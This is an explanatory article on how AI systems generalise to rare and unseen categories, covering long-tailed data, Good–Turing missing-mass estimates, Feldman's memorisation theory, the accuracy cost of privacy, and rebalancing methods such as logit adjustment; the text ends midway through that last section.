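# Generalisation to rare and unseen input categories in AI systems

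## What makes a category rare or unseen

Most AI systems now in use learn from examples, which are called training data. Generalisation is a system's ability to handle inputs that its training data did not contain. Training data never covers the world evenly. A few categories make up most of it, a great many appear only a handful of times each, and some never appear. Generalisation to rare and unseen categories concerns the last two groups. The problem arises in image classifiers, systems that answer questions from stores of facts, language models and driverless cars.

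A *training distribution* gives the probability of each kind of input when someone collects training data. A *category*, or class, is a label that people have chosen for sorting inputs. Both depend on human choices. *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2015) describes a survey in which 225 automatic cameras photographed passing animals in a Tanzanian national park and volunteers sorted the pictures into 48 categories. Male lions are one category, and lionesses and cubs are another. The volunteers did not distinguish between species of hare, and they labelled most birds "other bird". A bird species that was absent from the training data could therefore still belong to a category that the classifier had been trained on.

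Rarity also depends on the collection, so the same animal can be common for one system and rare for another. In the Serengeti data, warthogs appear about 90% as often as impala, a kind of antelope. Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026) used pictures from a project in Kenya for *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, and their largest training set had only 2% as many images of warthogs as of impala.

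### The head, the tail and Zipf's law

In a long-tailed distribution, a few categories are very common and a great many are rare, but the rare ones matter collectively. The common categories are called the head and the rare ones the tail, and there is no agreed line between them.

The best-known description of such data is Zipf's law, which takes its name from the American linguist George Kingsley Zipf. Sort the categories from the most common to the least, and the frequency of the category at rank $k$ is roughly proportional to $1/k$. For $N$ categories the exact form is

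$$p(k) = \frac{1}{k\,H_N}, \qquad H_N = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}.$$

Words in a language come fairly close. In the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. Starting from the count for "the", the law predicts about 35,000 and 23,300 for the other two. The Serengeti counts fall away much faster:

| Rank | Category | Capture events | Share of records | Zipf's law, from the top count |
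|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wildebeest | 100,660 | 30.1% | 100,660 |
| 2 | Zebra | 70,577 | 21.1% | 50,330 |
| 3 | Thomson's gazelle | 41,420 | 12.4% | 33,553 |
| 10 | Guinea fowl | 7,793 | 2.3% | 10,066 |
| 20 | Baboon | 1,556 | 0.46% | 5,033 |
| 30 | Aardvark | 386 | 0.12% | 3,355 |
| 40 | Striped hyena | 115 | 0.03% | 2,517 |
| 48 | Zorilla | 17 | 0.005% | 2,097 |

The 24 rarest of the 48 categories make up 1.7% of the 334,671 records. Under an exact Zipf distribution, they would make up 15%. "Long-tailed" therefore covers distributions with quite different shapes, and the reason to care about the tail depends on the shape. Under Zipf's law, the tail matters because it is a sizeable part of the data. The tail of the Serengeti data is small, but it includes leopards and rhinoceroses, and an ecologist may well value a record of either more than another record of a wildebeest.

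Counts like these require access to the training data, and companies often keep the data behind their largest models secret. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) instead used the frequency of eleven emotion words in English books. They compared it with how well two older vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, recognised those emotions in video. The correlation was 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL. This is consistent with the idea that models are worse at recognising emotions that are rare in their training data, but it doesn't settle the question. Eleven words is a small sample, and contempt may simply be harder to see on a face than happiness.

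### Four kinds of novelty

*Automatically identifying, counting, and describing wild animals in camera-trap images* (2017) reports neural networks that did all three for 48 species in photographs from the Serengeti. A hypothetical, fuller system describes each photograph by naming two things and the relation between them, such as "lion chasing zebra". A photograph can be new to this system in four ways.

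An unseen input may be a new example of a known type, such as a wildebeest that no camera has photographed before. Ordinary machine learning tests measure how well a system handles such inputs by scoring it on a randomly held-out part of the collected data.

It may show a new type. Experts who checked 4,149 of the Serengeti image sets came across one with a duiker, a small antelope missing from the list of 48. The volunteers had no way to answer correctly, and neither would a classifier with the same 48 possible outputs. (The probability that the next input belongs to a category absent from training is the missing mass.)

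An input may show a new relation between familiar things. For example, a system may recognise jackals and hares, but no training caption described one animal carrying another. *Understanding Spatial Relations through Multiple Modalities* (Dan, He and Roth, 2020) gives the example of a cat "beneath" a chair when the training captions had only put cats "under" chairs. The paper's image model could choose only from relations in its training data, so it necessarily scored zero on unseen ones.

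A photograph may also show an unseen combination of familiar things. Suppose the training data includes leopards in trees and lions under trees, but the new photograph shows a lion in a tree. Every word of the correct description appears in the training data, but not in that combination.

A photograph can be new in several ways at once. A duiker in a tree is a new type and therefore also a new pairing. The term *unseen combination* is useful only for cases where every part is familiar, because otherwise it would also cover the other kinds of novelty.

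Several fields use these terms differently. Linguists call a distinct word a type and each occurrence of it a token, so "the" is one type with 69,971 tokens in the Brown Corpus. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) uses "type-based" in this sense, for models of word formation that ignore how often a word occurs. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for language models, uses "type" the same way and reports that 5% of vocabulary types account for roughly half of overall perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In this usage, a type-level score averages over distinct words, whether or not any of them are new.

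Knowledge graphs store facts as triples of entity, relation and entity. *Graphlets as Building Blocks for Structural Vocabulary in Knowledge Graph Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes tests with unseen entities, tests with unseen relations and tests with both. An entity is often an individual, such as one person, and an unseen person is a new example of a known type.

The meaning of "relation" also varies. SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, sorts novelty into eight levels, which *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) lists as objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. A lion chasing a zebra would probably count as an action or an interaction in this scheme. The duiker would be a new agent, since *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) separates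 agents from objects by whether they pursue goals.

Even within work on images, the labels can mislead. Dan and colleagues' "unseen subject" test holds back pairs of subject and relation, so it tests unseen combinations. The model may have seen many children in training, but never a child flying something.

From here on, *type-level generalisation* means handling a kind of thing when the training data contains few or no examples of it. *Relation-level generalisation* means the same for a relation between things. Neither term covers new individuals of a known kind.

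### Three levels in question answering

The most careful separation of these cases comes from question answering over knowledge graphs. Gu, Sadler and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond I.I.D*, built a set of 64,331 questions, GrailQA, on top of Freebase, a large public knowledge graph. Behind each question lies a logical form, a small formal query that retrieves the answer. Its building blocks are *schema items*: relations such as "producer", classes such as "theatre" and functions such as "at least". Write $S_{train}$ for all the schema items in the training questions and $S_q$ for those in a new question $q$. The three levels are then:

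- I.i.d. (short for "independent and identically distributed"): $S_q \subseteq S_{train}$, and the question comes from the same distribution as the training questions. If training asked which theatres hold at least 2,000 people, "Which theatres hold at least 5,000 people?" belongs here.
- Compositional: $S_q \subseteq S_{train}$, but the logical form is absent from training. An example of theirs amounts to "Which theatres with a capacity of at least 10,000 have staged something that Bob Boyett produced?"
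- Zero-shot: at least one item of $S_q$ lies outside $S_{train}$. "What home games did the Oakland Raiders play?" is zero-shot, because no training question touched on American football.

Names of individuals do not count as schema items, so a question about an obscure hotel chain can still be i.i.d. The compositional level covers new combinations of schema items seen in training. The zero-shot level includes both new types and new relations, so a single zero-shot score cannot be used to compare performance on the two.

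About half of the test questions are zero-shot, and the rest are split evenly between the other two levels. One of the 2021 systems used BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text. Gu and colleagues replaced BERT with an older set of fixed word representations and compared the two versions by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. F1 fell only from 53.9 to 51.6 on i.i.d. questions but from 29.3 to 3.1 on zero-shot questions, so an i.i.d. test alone would have missed most of the difference. When asked about the Raiders' home games, the version without BERT chose a relation for a team's stadium, which it had seen in training.

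The best 2021 system scored 67.0 on i.i.d. questions, 53.9 on compositional questions and 55.7 on zero-shot questions. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *GAPD*, report 93.8, 87.0 and 88.7. Both systems scored lowest on compositional questions, so the levels describe kinds of novelty rather than degrees of difficulty. Compositional questions may be harder partly because they can chain several familiar relations where a zero-shot question needs one unfamiliar relation, and the 2021 scores fell quickly as questions grew more complex.

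Sun and colleagues also tested general-purpose models by prompting them, without training them on GrailQA. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 68.6, 68.8 and 81.9, with its highest score on the zero-shot level. Zero-shot questions need not be harder for a prompted model, because the levels are defined against GrailQA's training questions, which it never learned from. *Schema-Anchored Latent Reasoning for Semantic Parsing-Based Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Gao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) still reports results on the same three splits, which remain meaningful for systems trained on GrailQA. For a model trained on much of the web, outsiders usually cannot check whether a category is unseen.

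### How an average hides the tail

Suppose one class makes up 99% of inputs and another 1%, and a classifier gets 2% of the common class and 40% of the rare class wrong. Its overall error is

$$0.99 \times 2\% + 0.01 \times 40\% = 2.38\%.$$

*Class-balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracies on each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. By this measure, the classifier's error is $(2\% + 40\%)/2 = 21\%$. A classifier that always predicts the common class has a lower overall error, only 1%, but its class-balanced error is 50%.

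The effect is just as strong with real frequencies. The 2017 Serengeti system identified animals with over 93.8% accuracy. On the counts in the table's source, a system that was always right on the 16 most common categories and always wrong on the other 32, including cheetahs and hippopotamuses, would score 94.3%. The 2017 networks may not have behaved like that, but their overall accuracy alone does not rule it out. In studies of relations in images, a few frequent relations likewise dominate overall recall, the share of true relations that a system finds. *Hallucinate, Ground, Repeat* (2025) therefore calculates recall for each relation and averages the results.

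Training also favours common classes, because a system that minimises its average error gains most from getting them right. Hockerts and colleagues compared training on 700 images per species with training on all available images. The unbalanced data generally raised accuracy on common species and lowered it on rare ones, mostly by 5 to 10%. Classifiers trained on balanced data mistook plains zebras for the rarer Grévy's zebras about as often as the reverse, while those trained on unbalanced data tended to mistake Grévy's zebras for plains zebras but not the reverse.

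A weakness of class-balanced accuracy is that it is noisy when a category has few examples. Scored against the experts' table, the Serengeti volunteers' answers were 97.6% correct overall and 90.6% correct when averaged over the table's 39 categories. But the experts' sample contained only one rodent, which the volunteers got wrong. A correct answer on that picture would have raised the class-balanced figure to 93.2%.

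Image benchmarks define rarity partly by grouping classes by their number of training images. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2019) introduced a split in *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* that researchers still use, as in *Long-Tailed Recognition via Information-Preservable Two-Stage Learning* (2025). *Many-shot* classes have more than 100 training images, *medium-shot* classes 20 to 100, and *few-shot* classes fewer than 20. The 2019 paper's main benchmark, ImageNet-LT, has 1,000 classes with between 5 and 1,280 training images each. *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (2020) counts 391 many-shot, 473 medium-shot and 136 few-shot classes in it. The test set has 50 images of every class, so overall and class-balanced accuracy are the same. But few-shot classes make up only 13.6% of the test set, so a 50-point fall in accuracy on them would lower overall accuracy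 by less than 7 points, which is a good reason to report the three groups separately.

The thresholds are absolute counts, so a class can be many-shot even if it makes up a tiny share of the data. If each Serengeti capture event were one training image, the striped hyena, at 0.03% of the records, would be a many-shot class, and the zorilla would be the only few-shot one.

When inputs arrive by chance, a fault that affects one input in a million causes about one failure per million inputs. Under adversarial selection, where someone picks inputs because the system fails on them, the same fault can cause a failure every time, however rare the input is in ordinary use.

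## How much a training set leaves out

The missing mass, the chance that the next input belongs to an unseen category, can be estimated from the training data alone, even though the data contains no examples of such categories. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to do this during the Second World War, while working on German ciphers at Bletchley Park. Their method needs only a count of the singletons, the categories that occur exactly once.

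### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose that an automatic camera has taken 20 photographs:

| Animal | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Wildebeest | 7 |
| Zebra | 5 |
| Thomson's gazelle | 3 |
| Impala | 2 |
| Warthog | 1 |
| Baboon | 1 |
| Aardvark | 1 |

Take one photograph out at random and look for its animal among the other 19. The search fails only for the warthog, the baboon and the aardvark, so it fails 3 times in 20. A new photograph from the same camera stands to these 20 much as the removed one stood to the other 19. There is therefore roughly a 15% chance that it will show an animal not yet in the sample. For $n$ inputs with $N_1$ singletons among them, the estimate is

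$$\text{missing mass} \approx \frac{N_1}{n}.$$

A little algebra shows how close this comes. Let category $i$ have probability $p_i$, and let the inputs be independent draws. The category is absent from all $n$ draws with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, and it occurs exactly once with probability $n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Adding up over the categories gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{missing mass}] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n, \qquad \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{N_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}.$$

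The second sum equals the expected missing mass after $n-1$ draws instead of $n$. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, by at most $1/n$.

Taking out one photograph at a time also shows that a category seen once is, on average, rarer than its share of the sample suggests. The removed animal appears exactly once among the other 19 only if it is an impala, which is true for 2 of the 20 photographs. The three singletons (the warthog, the baboon and the aardvark) therefore have an estimated combined probability of 10%, or 3.3% each, although each makes up 5% of the sample.

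With only 20 photographs, these figures are rough. If a second aardvark had appeared in place of one wildebeest, the estimated missing mass would have been 10%. Larger samples reduce this noise, but the estimate still applies only to the source of the sample, so photographs from Tanzania cannot give the missing mass for Kenya. It also still gives only the total probability of the missing categories, not how many there are. A missing mass of 15% could be one fairly common animal that the camera happened to miss, or a hundred rare ones.

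The method also relies on someone recording new categories as they appear. The Serengeti counts contain no singletons, so the estimated missing mass is zero. But the cameras photographed a duiker, which could not appear in the counts as a singleton because it was not on the volunteers' list.

### Why one example can be worth memorising

When an input falls in the missing mass, a classifier can only guess or reason from related categories. With a singleton, a learning algorithm can either learn the label of the one example or treat the example as noise. Neural networks usually learn the label. They tend to reach 95–100% accuracy on their training data even where they score only 50–80% on test data, so they must also be fitting oddities and mislabelled examples. Classical theory regards this as overfitting, but Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that it can be necessary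 for the best achievable accuracy.

The model treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, divide by species, angle and setting, and many of the resulting groups are small. Subpopulations need not match any named category. In the simplest version, each subpopulation is a single item with one correct label. There are $N$ items, and the algorithm receives $n$ labelled draws without knowing how frequent any item is. The model draws each item's frequency at random from a list, such as the frequencies of Zipf's law, then rescales the frequencies to sum to 1. It chooses the labels separately at random, so an item's label reveals nothing about its frequency.

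Bayes' rule then gives the expected frequency of an item that has occurred exactly once. If the item's true frequency is $\alpha$, the chance that it turns up in one particular draw and in none of the others is $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$. Weighting every possible $\alpha$ by that chance and averaging gives

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]},$$

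where the expectations run over the possible frequencies of a single item.

A classifier's error is a sum over items: the chance that it labels the item wrongly, times the item's frequency. For an item in the training data, the algorithm can bring this term to zero by repeating the label it saw. If it gets a singleton wrong instead, the term is $\tau_1$ on average. For items outside the training data, no algorithm can do better than the most probable guess. Adding the terms up yields the theorem:

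$$\text{expected error} \;\geq\; \text{optimum} + \tau_1 \times \mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons not fitted}].$$

The optimum here is the lowest expected error any algorithm could reach from the same data. An algorithm fits an example if the trained classifier assigns that example its training label. The full theorem adds similar terms for items that occur twice, three times and so on.

The value $\tau_1$ is an average over singletons that are worth learning and singletons that are not, and the algorithm cannot distinguish them. A case in the paper, scaled down here to 100 training examples, shows this. It has 50 items with a frequency of 1/100 each and 5,000 items with a frequency of 1/10,000 each. On average, about 18 items from the first group and 50 from the second will occur exactly once. Learning the label of one of those 18 covers 1% of all future inputs, compared with 0.01% for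 one of the 50. If the algorithm could distinguish the groups, it could skip the 50 and lose half a percent of future inputs. But nothing in the data separates the 68 items, and ignoring them all would lose 19% of future inputs, so the best policy is to learn all 68, even though most are nearly worthless.

The conclusion depends on enough items having a frequency near $1/n$. If every item were either common enough to occur many times or so rare that even all the singletons together hardly mattered, there could still be many singletons, but ignoring them would barely increase the error.

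Zipf's law puts plenty of weight near $1/n$. For 50,000 items and 50,000 samples, Feldman calculates that about 17% of the samples are singletons and that each one left unfitted costs at least $0.47/n$. The least frequent item of all has a frequency of about $0.09/n$, so an algorithm that assumed the worst about every singleton would undervalue the average one by a factor of five. Working through the same distribution by how often each item occurs gives these expected values:

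| Times in the training data | Items | Share of future inputs | Error with ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 37,300 | 17% | 15%, whatever the algorithm does |
| Once | 8,500 | 8% | 0% if fitted, 7% if guessed |
| Twice or more | 4,200 | 75% | 0% if fitted |

With ten equally likely classes, a guess is wrong 90% of the time. The lowest achievable error, which comes from the missing mass, is therefore $0.17 \times 0.9$, or about 15%. Guessing on the singletons adds $0.17 \times 0.9 \times 0.47$, or about 7 percentage points. Almost three quarters of the items never appear in training, but the items that appear once still account for a sizeable part of the avoidable error.

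Even when some training labels are wrong, fitting a singleton's recorded label remains the best policy as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. The benefit shrinks as the recorded label's lead over the next most likely label narrows. Fitting the recorded label is not the best policy for a mislabelled example in a large subpopulation, because the other examples reveal the correct label.

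Real photographs almost never repeat exactly, so learning the label of one photograph is useful only if it changes the predictions for similar ones. The theorem extends to this case with a multiplier for how strongly the prediction on one example carries over to the rest of its subpopulation. The strength of this link in practice has to be measured experimentally.

### Measuring memorisation in image classifiers

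An experiment needs a definition of memorisation that it can measure. Feldman compares two versions of the training data $S$, one with example $i$ and one without it. For a training algorithm $A$ and an example with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$,

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S \setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i],$$

where $h$ is the trained classifier and the probabilities cover the randomness of training. Suppose that a network labels a strange picture of a bee correctly in 95% of training runs that include the picture and in 15% of runs that leave it out. The score is then 0.80. An ordinary picture of a bee scores near zero, because the network gets it right either way. Averaged over the training set, the score is expected to equal the gap between training accuracy and test accuracy, apart from a tiny correction. A network that gets all its training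 labels right and 76% of its test labels right has therefore memorised a good deal, with an average score of about 0.24.

Measuring the score directly would mean retraining the network many times without each example in turn, which takes millions of runs for a set of 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. About 70% of the networks therefore trained on any given example and the rest did not, so the same networks could be used to score every example. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

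About 32% of the ImageNet training examples had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. The highest-scoring examples were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled pictures, much as the theory predicts. Removing that 32% lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, somewhat more than the drop of about 2.6 points from removing a random 32%.

A sharper test looks for individual pairs. If a singleton helps with its own subpopulation, adding one training picture should raise accuracy on a particular test picture. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of the same class in which the training example had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of a correct answer on the test example by at least 0.15:

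| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test examples in the pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| As a share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test examples that depend on only one training example | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training examples in these pairs, which make up at most 2% of the training set. Accuracy on the 888 affected test pictures fell from 72% to 45%. Overall accuracy fell by 2.54 points, and those 888 pictures accounted for 2.38 of them. The removed examples had improved accuracy on the test pictures that resembled them and on almost nothing else, which matches the model's assumption about rare subpopulations.

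Some of these lookalikes are flaws in the datasets. CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates, and pairs with an influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or pictures from the same series. Memorising a training picture helps a model classify a copy of it in the test set, but that doesn't show that memorisation helps with new pictures. However, more than 80% of the pairs fell below 0.4, and most of those showed similar objects in separate photographs. The results support the theory, although the CIFAR-100 figures probably overstate the benefit of memorisation.

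Another experiment on ImageNet suggests the opposite. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) used a different estimate of how strongly each training example affects the prediction on itself. It reports that removing the examples with the lowest values, the typical ones, hurt accuracy more than removing the same number with the highest. The difference in measures may explain the conflict, since the examples with high values also looked harder to recognise or possibly mislabelled. Feldman's theorem requires only that leaving memorised examples unfitted lowers accuracy, not that they matter more than typical ones.

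### The cost of privacy and compression to rare groups

Memorisation is also a privacy risk, because an attacker may be able to work out from a trained model whether someone's record was in the training data. Differential privacy is a formal guarantee against this. It requires that for any two datasets $Z$ and $Z'$ that differ in one entry, and for any set $O$ of possible outcomes of training $M$,

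$$\Pr[M(Z) \in O] \;\leq\; e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(Z') \in O] + \delta.$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give more privacy. They also limit how much any single example can change a prediction, which is what the memorisation score measures. If a singleton's label could be any of ten classes, an algorithm trained without it has a 10% chance of guessing the label. A private algorithm trained on it can raise that chance to at most $e^\varepsilon \times 10\% + \delta$. For $\varepsilon = 1.8$ and a negligible $\delta$, this is about 60%, whereas an ordinary algorithm could reach 100%.

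The loss falls hardest on groups for which the data holds many singletons. Feldman works through an example with ten classes and groups of subpopulations that each follow Zipf's law, for an algorithm whose memorisation score can never exceed 0.5:

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Best possible error | Least extra error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
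| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

A group with a fifth of the data loses more than twice as much accuracy as the original group under the same limit, and so does a group of the original size that is five times as varied. But the original group's error grows most in proportion to its starting level. It nearly doubles, while the other two groups' error rises by about 30%. The limit therefore hurts rare groups most in percentage points, which is usually the measure that matters to the people a system gets wrong.

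DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, caps the size of each example's contribution to every training update and adds random noise to the total. A thousand similar pictures of wildebeest push the network in the same direction, so together they outweigh the noise. A single unusual picture has no similar pictures to reinforce it, so the noise can obscure its contribution.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, analysed this mechanism in a small two-layer network. As the noise increases, their upper limit on the error grows faster for atypical examples than for the data as a whole. Their experiments matter more, because an upper limit doesn't show the actual error. They trained networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ranked the test pictures by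 how much each one added to the variation within its class. Accuracy was almost the same on typical and atypical pictures without privacy, but markedly lower on the atypical ones with it. They used $\varepsilon = 8$, at which the general bound above exceeds 100% and so rules out nothing for ten classes, so the harm evidently starts well before privacy is strict enough for the formal guarantee to make it unavoidable.

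Neither dataset has rare classes, so that experiment concerns atypical members of common classes. For rare classes, Zhang and colleagues cite Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who found in 2019 that private training lowered accuracy more for minority classes than for majority ones.

Model compression shrinks a network so that it needs less memory or computing power, and this too can reduce its capacity to memorise. Feldman and Zhang expect compression to have the same uneven effect, and later experiments on compressed networks found that errors rose most on atypical examples. A developer who checks only overall accuracy after compression could easily miss this. One possible remedy is to compress or regularise less for the groups that depend most on memorisation. Developers could also relax the privacy setting for those groups, which would improve accuracy for their members but put their privacy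 at greater risk.

Some tasks require a model to memorise more than labels. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) constructed prediction problems in which every sufficiently accurate algorithm must store nearly all the information in a large part of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) extends this work and finds that such storage is necessary in some problems with many yes-or-no attributes when only one training example is relevant. Both papers prove that such problems exist by constructing them, which doesn't establish how often practical tasks have this property.

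### When other examples supply the answer

The theorem shows how much failing to fit a singleton increases the expected error. An algorithm must *memorise* the singleton only if it couldn't have worked out the label from the other examples. The chance of getting an example wrong after training on it equals the chance of getting it wrong without training on it, minus the memorisation score. If the rest of the data already gives the right label 90% of the time, a score of 0.1 is enough for a perfect fit. Feldman's worked numbers assume instead that the other subpopulations give no clue to the label. They are therefore likely to overstate the need for memorisation wherever categories share visible features, such as the feathers on birds photographed from different angles.

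*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, lists two other conditions that matter. Rare subpopulations must together form a sizeable part of the data, perhaps 5–10%, and the rate of wrong labels must be low among examples that the algorithm can't distinguish from noise. Memorising labels in the tail makes little sense if most of them are wrong.

The effect of shared features is hard to separate from that of memorisation, because the network learns the features from the same examples. To save time, Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal features fixed, and retrained only the final layer on random subsets. The number of examples with a memorisation score above 0.25 dropped from 18,099 to 38. The memorisation had taken place in the features, where retraining the last layer couldn't detect it. The network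 that produced them had already trained on every picture and had learned to place the odd ones close to the rest of their class. The drop therefore doesn't show that good features make memorisation unnecessary.

Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson (2022), in *Long-Tailed Learning Requires Feature Learning*, construct a task in which each sentence is a string of words. Each word belongs to a hidden concept such as "dairy" or "vegetable", and the sequence of concepts determines the sentence's category. Some sequences have many training sentences and others have only one. A test sentence might be "butter, yogurt, carrot, beef, lettuce", when the only training sentence with the same sequence is "cheese, butter, lettuce, chicken, leek". The two sentences have different words at every position, but a network can still match them if it has learned from the common sequences that words for the same concept,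 such as butter and cheese, are interchangeable.

With the right features, copying the label of the most similar training sentence gives no errors, but with features fixed in advance, the same rule fails on at least 98.4% of the rare sentences, averaged over all possible tasks with 150 words, five concepts and 1,000 categories. Even learned features don't replace the single example, because without it nothing would connect that sequence to its category. The features let one memorised label serve every sentence with the same sequence, and this link is the multiplier in Feldman's extended theorem. Shared features can therefore make memorisation more useful as well as less necessary. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) shows that features seen only once can even help with new combinations.

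Recent experiments that suppress memorisation give mixed results. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, assigned each training picture a random label alongside its real one. They added a layer trained to predict the random label from the network's internal features, which is possible only if the features identify the individual picture. On ImageNet, the layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. They then penalised the network for features that made these predictions possible. At the best setting, ImageNet test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, even a weak penalty lowered test accuracy.

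Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation helps when a dataset has few examples of each category. That fits the direction of the results, since CIFAR-100 has 500 training pictures per class and ImageNet has about 1,300 on average. But the two experiments also used different kinds of network, so dataset size may not be the cause. The ImageNet gain does not contradict Feldman's theorem, because a network can lose the ability to tell individual pictures apart and still label an unusual picture correctly.

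Memorisation does clear harm when it replaces learning something more general. *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, by Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, describes models that reach zero training error by memorising examples instead of learning the general pattern that explains them. Such a model does poorly on those examples when they are held out of training, and the paper proposes using held-out predictions from a second model to correct for this. Failure on a held-out example is not enough to identify the problem, because a model will also fail on a true singleton, whose label no other example could have supplied.

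## Learning classes that have few examples

A network can memorise the few training pictures of a rare class and still mislabel new ones. It may have seen too few pictures to learn what the class looks like, or it may favour the common class whenever a picture could belong to either a rare class or a common one. The second problem is much easier to correct, and most standard remedies address only that one.

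An image classifier has two parts. The backbone turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer combines the features into one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$ of a picture $x$ into probabilities:

$$p_y(x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss. For a picture whose correct class is $y$, this is $-\log p_y(x)$, averaged over the training data.

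### Why ordinary training neglects rare classes

Each training picture raises the logit of its own class in proportion to $1-p_y$ and lowers every other logit in proportion to that class's probability. Suppose a network is trained on 99 pictures of a common class and one of a rare class, can't yet tell them apart, and gives each class a probability of 0.5. The common pictures push the rare logit down with a total force of 49.5, while the rare picture pushes it up with a force of 0.5. They balance only when the rare class has a probability of 0.01, which is its share of the training data.

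The network has then learned the frequency of the class as a *prior*, a probability that applies before it looks at the picture. Bayes' rule shows where the prior enters:

$$P(y \mid x) \;\propto\; P(x \mid y)\,P(y).$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the picture fits the class, and the second is the prior. A network that estimates the left-hand side well has both factors built into its logits. Including the prior gives the most correct answers when the inputs in use have the same mix of classes as the training data, but it is a disadvantage when the mix differs or when the aim is high class-balanced accuracy.

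Networks can perform much worse on classes that have few examples. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) trained a network in the ordinary way on ImageNet-LT. It scored 65.9% on many-shot classes, 37.5% on medium-shot classes and 7.7% on few-shot classes.

### Resampling and reweighting

The most direct remedies change how much each training example counts. Resampling changes how often training uses it. If class $j$ has $n_j$ examples, the next example comes from that class with probability

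$$p_j = \frac{n_j^{\,q}}{\sum_i n_i^{\,q}}.$$

With $q=1$, this is ordinary training, and with $q=0$, every class is equally likely. Square-root sampling uses $q=1/2$. A fourth rule starts with ordinary sampling and moves gradually to class-balanced sampling. Kang and colleagues compared all four on ImageNet-LT:

| Classes | Ordinary | Square-root | Gradual | Class-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
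| Few-shot | 7.7% | 17.0% | 19.4% | 15.5% |
| Medium-shot | 37.5% | 41.2% | 43.2% | 40.1% |
| Many-shot | 65.9% | 64.3% | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| All | 44.4% | 46.8% | 47.2% | 45.1% |

Fully balanced sampling helped the few-shot classes least of the three alternatives. It uses each picture in the smallest ImageNet-LT class 256 times as often as each picture in the largest. Repeating the same 5 pictures so often makes the network more likely to overfit to them. Discarding pictures of common classes avoids this repetition but loses much of the variety within those classes.

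Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by $1/\pi_y$, where $\pi_y$ is the share of class $y$ in the training data, and leaves the sampling unchanged. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) explain in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* why this can have little effect. A large network can usually fit almost all its training labels, and once the loss on every example is close to zero, weighting it changes almost nothing. The weights can also make training unstable. If a class is 256 times rarer than another, its examples get 256 times the weight, and a single one can cause an abnormally large update.

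### Logit adjustment and Balanced Softmax

If the prior is the problem, the simplest remedy is to divide it out. Dividing a probability by $\pi_y$ is the same as subtracting $\log \pi_y$ from the logit, so the adjusted classifier chooses the class with the highest value of

$$f_y(x) - \tau \log \pi_y.$$

The constant $\tau$ is normally 1. This is logit adjustment, and it needs no retraining.

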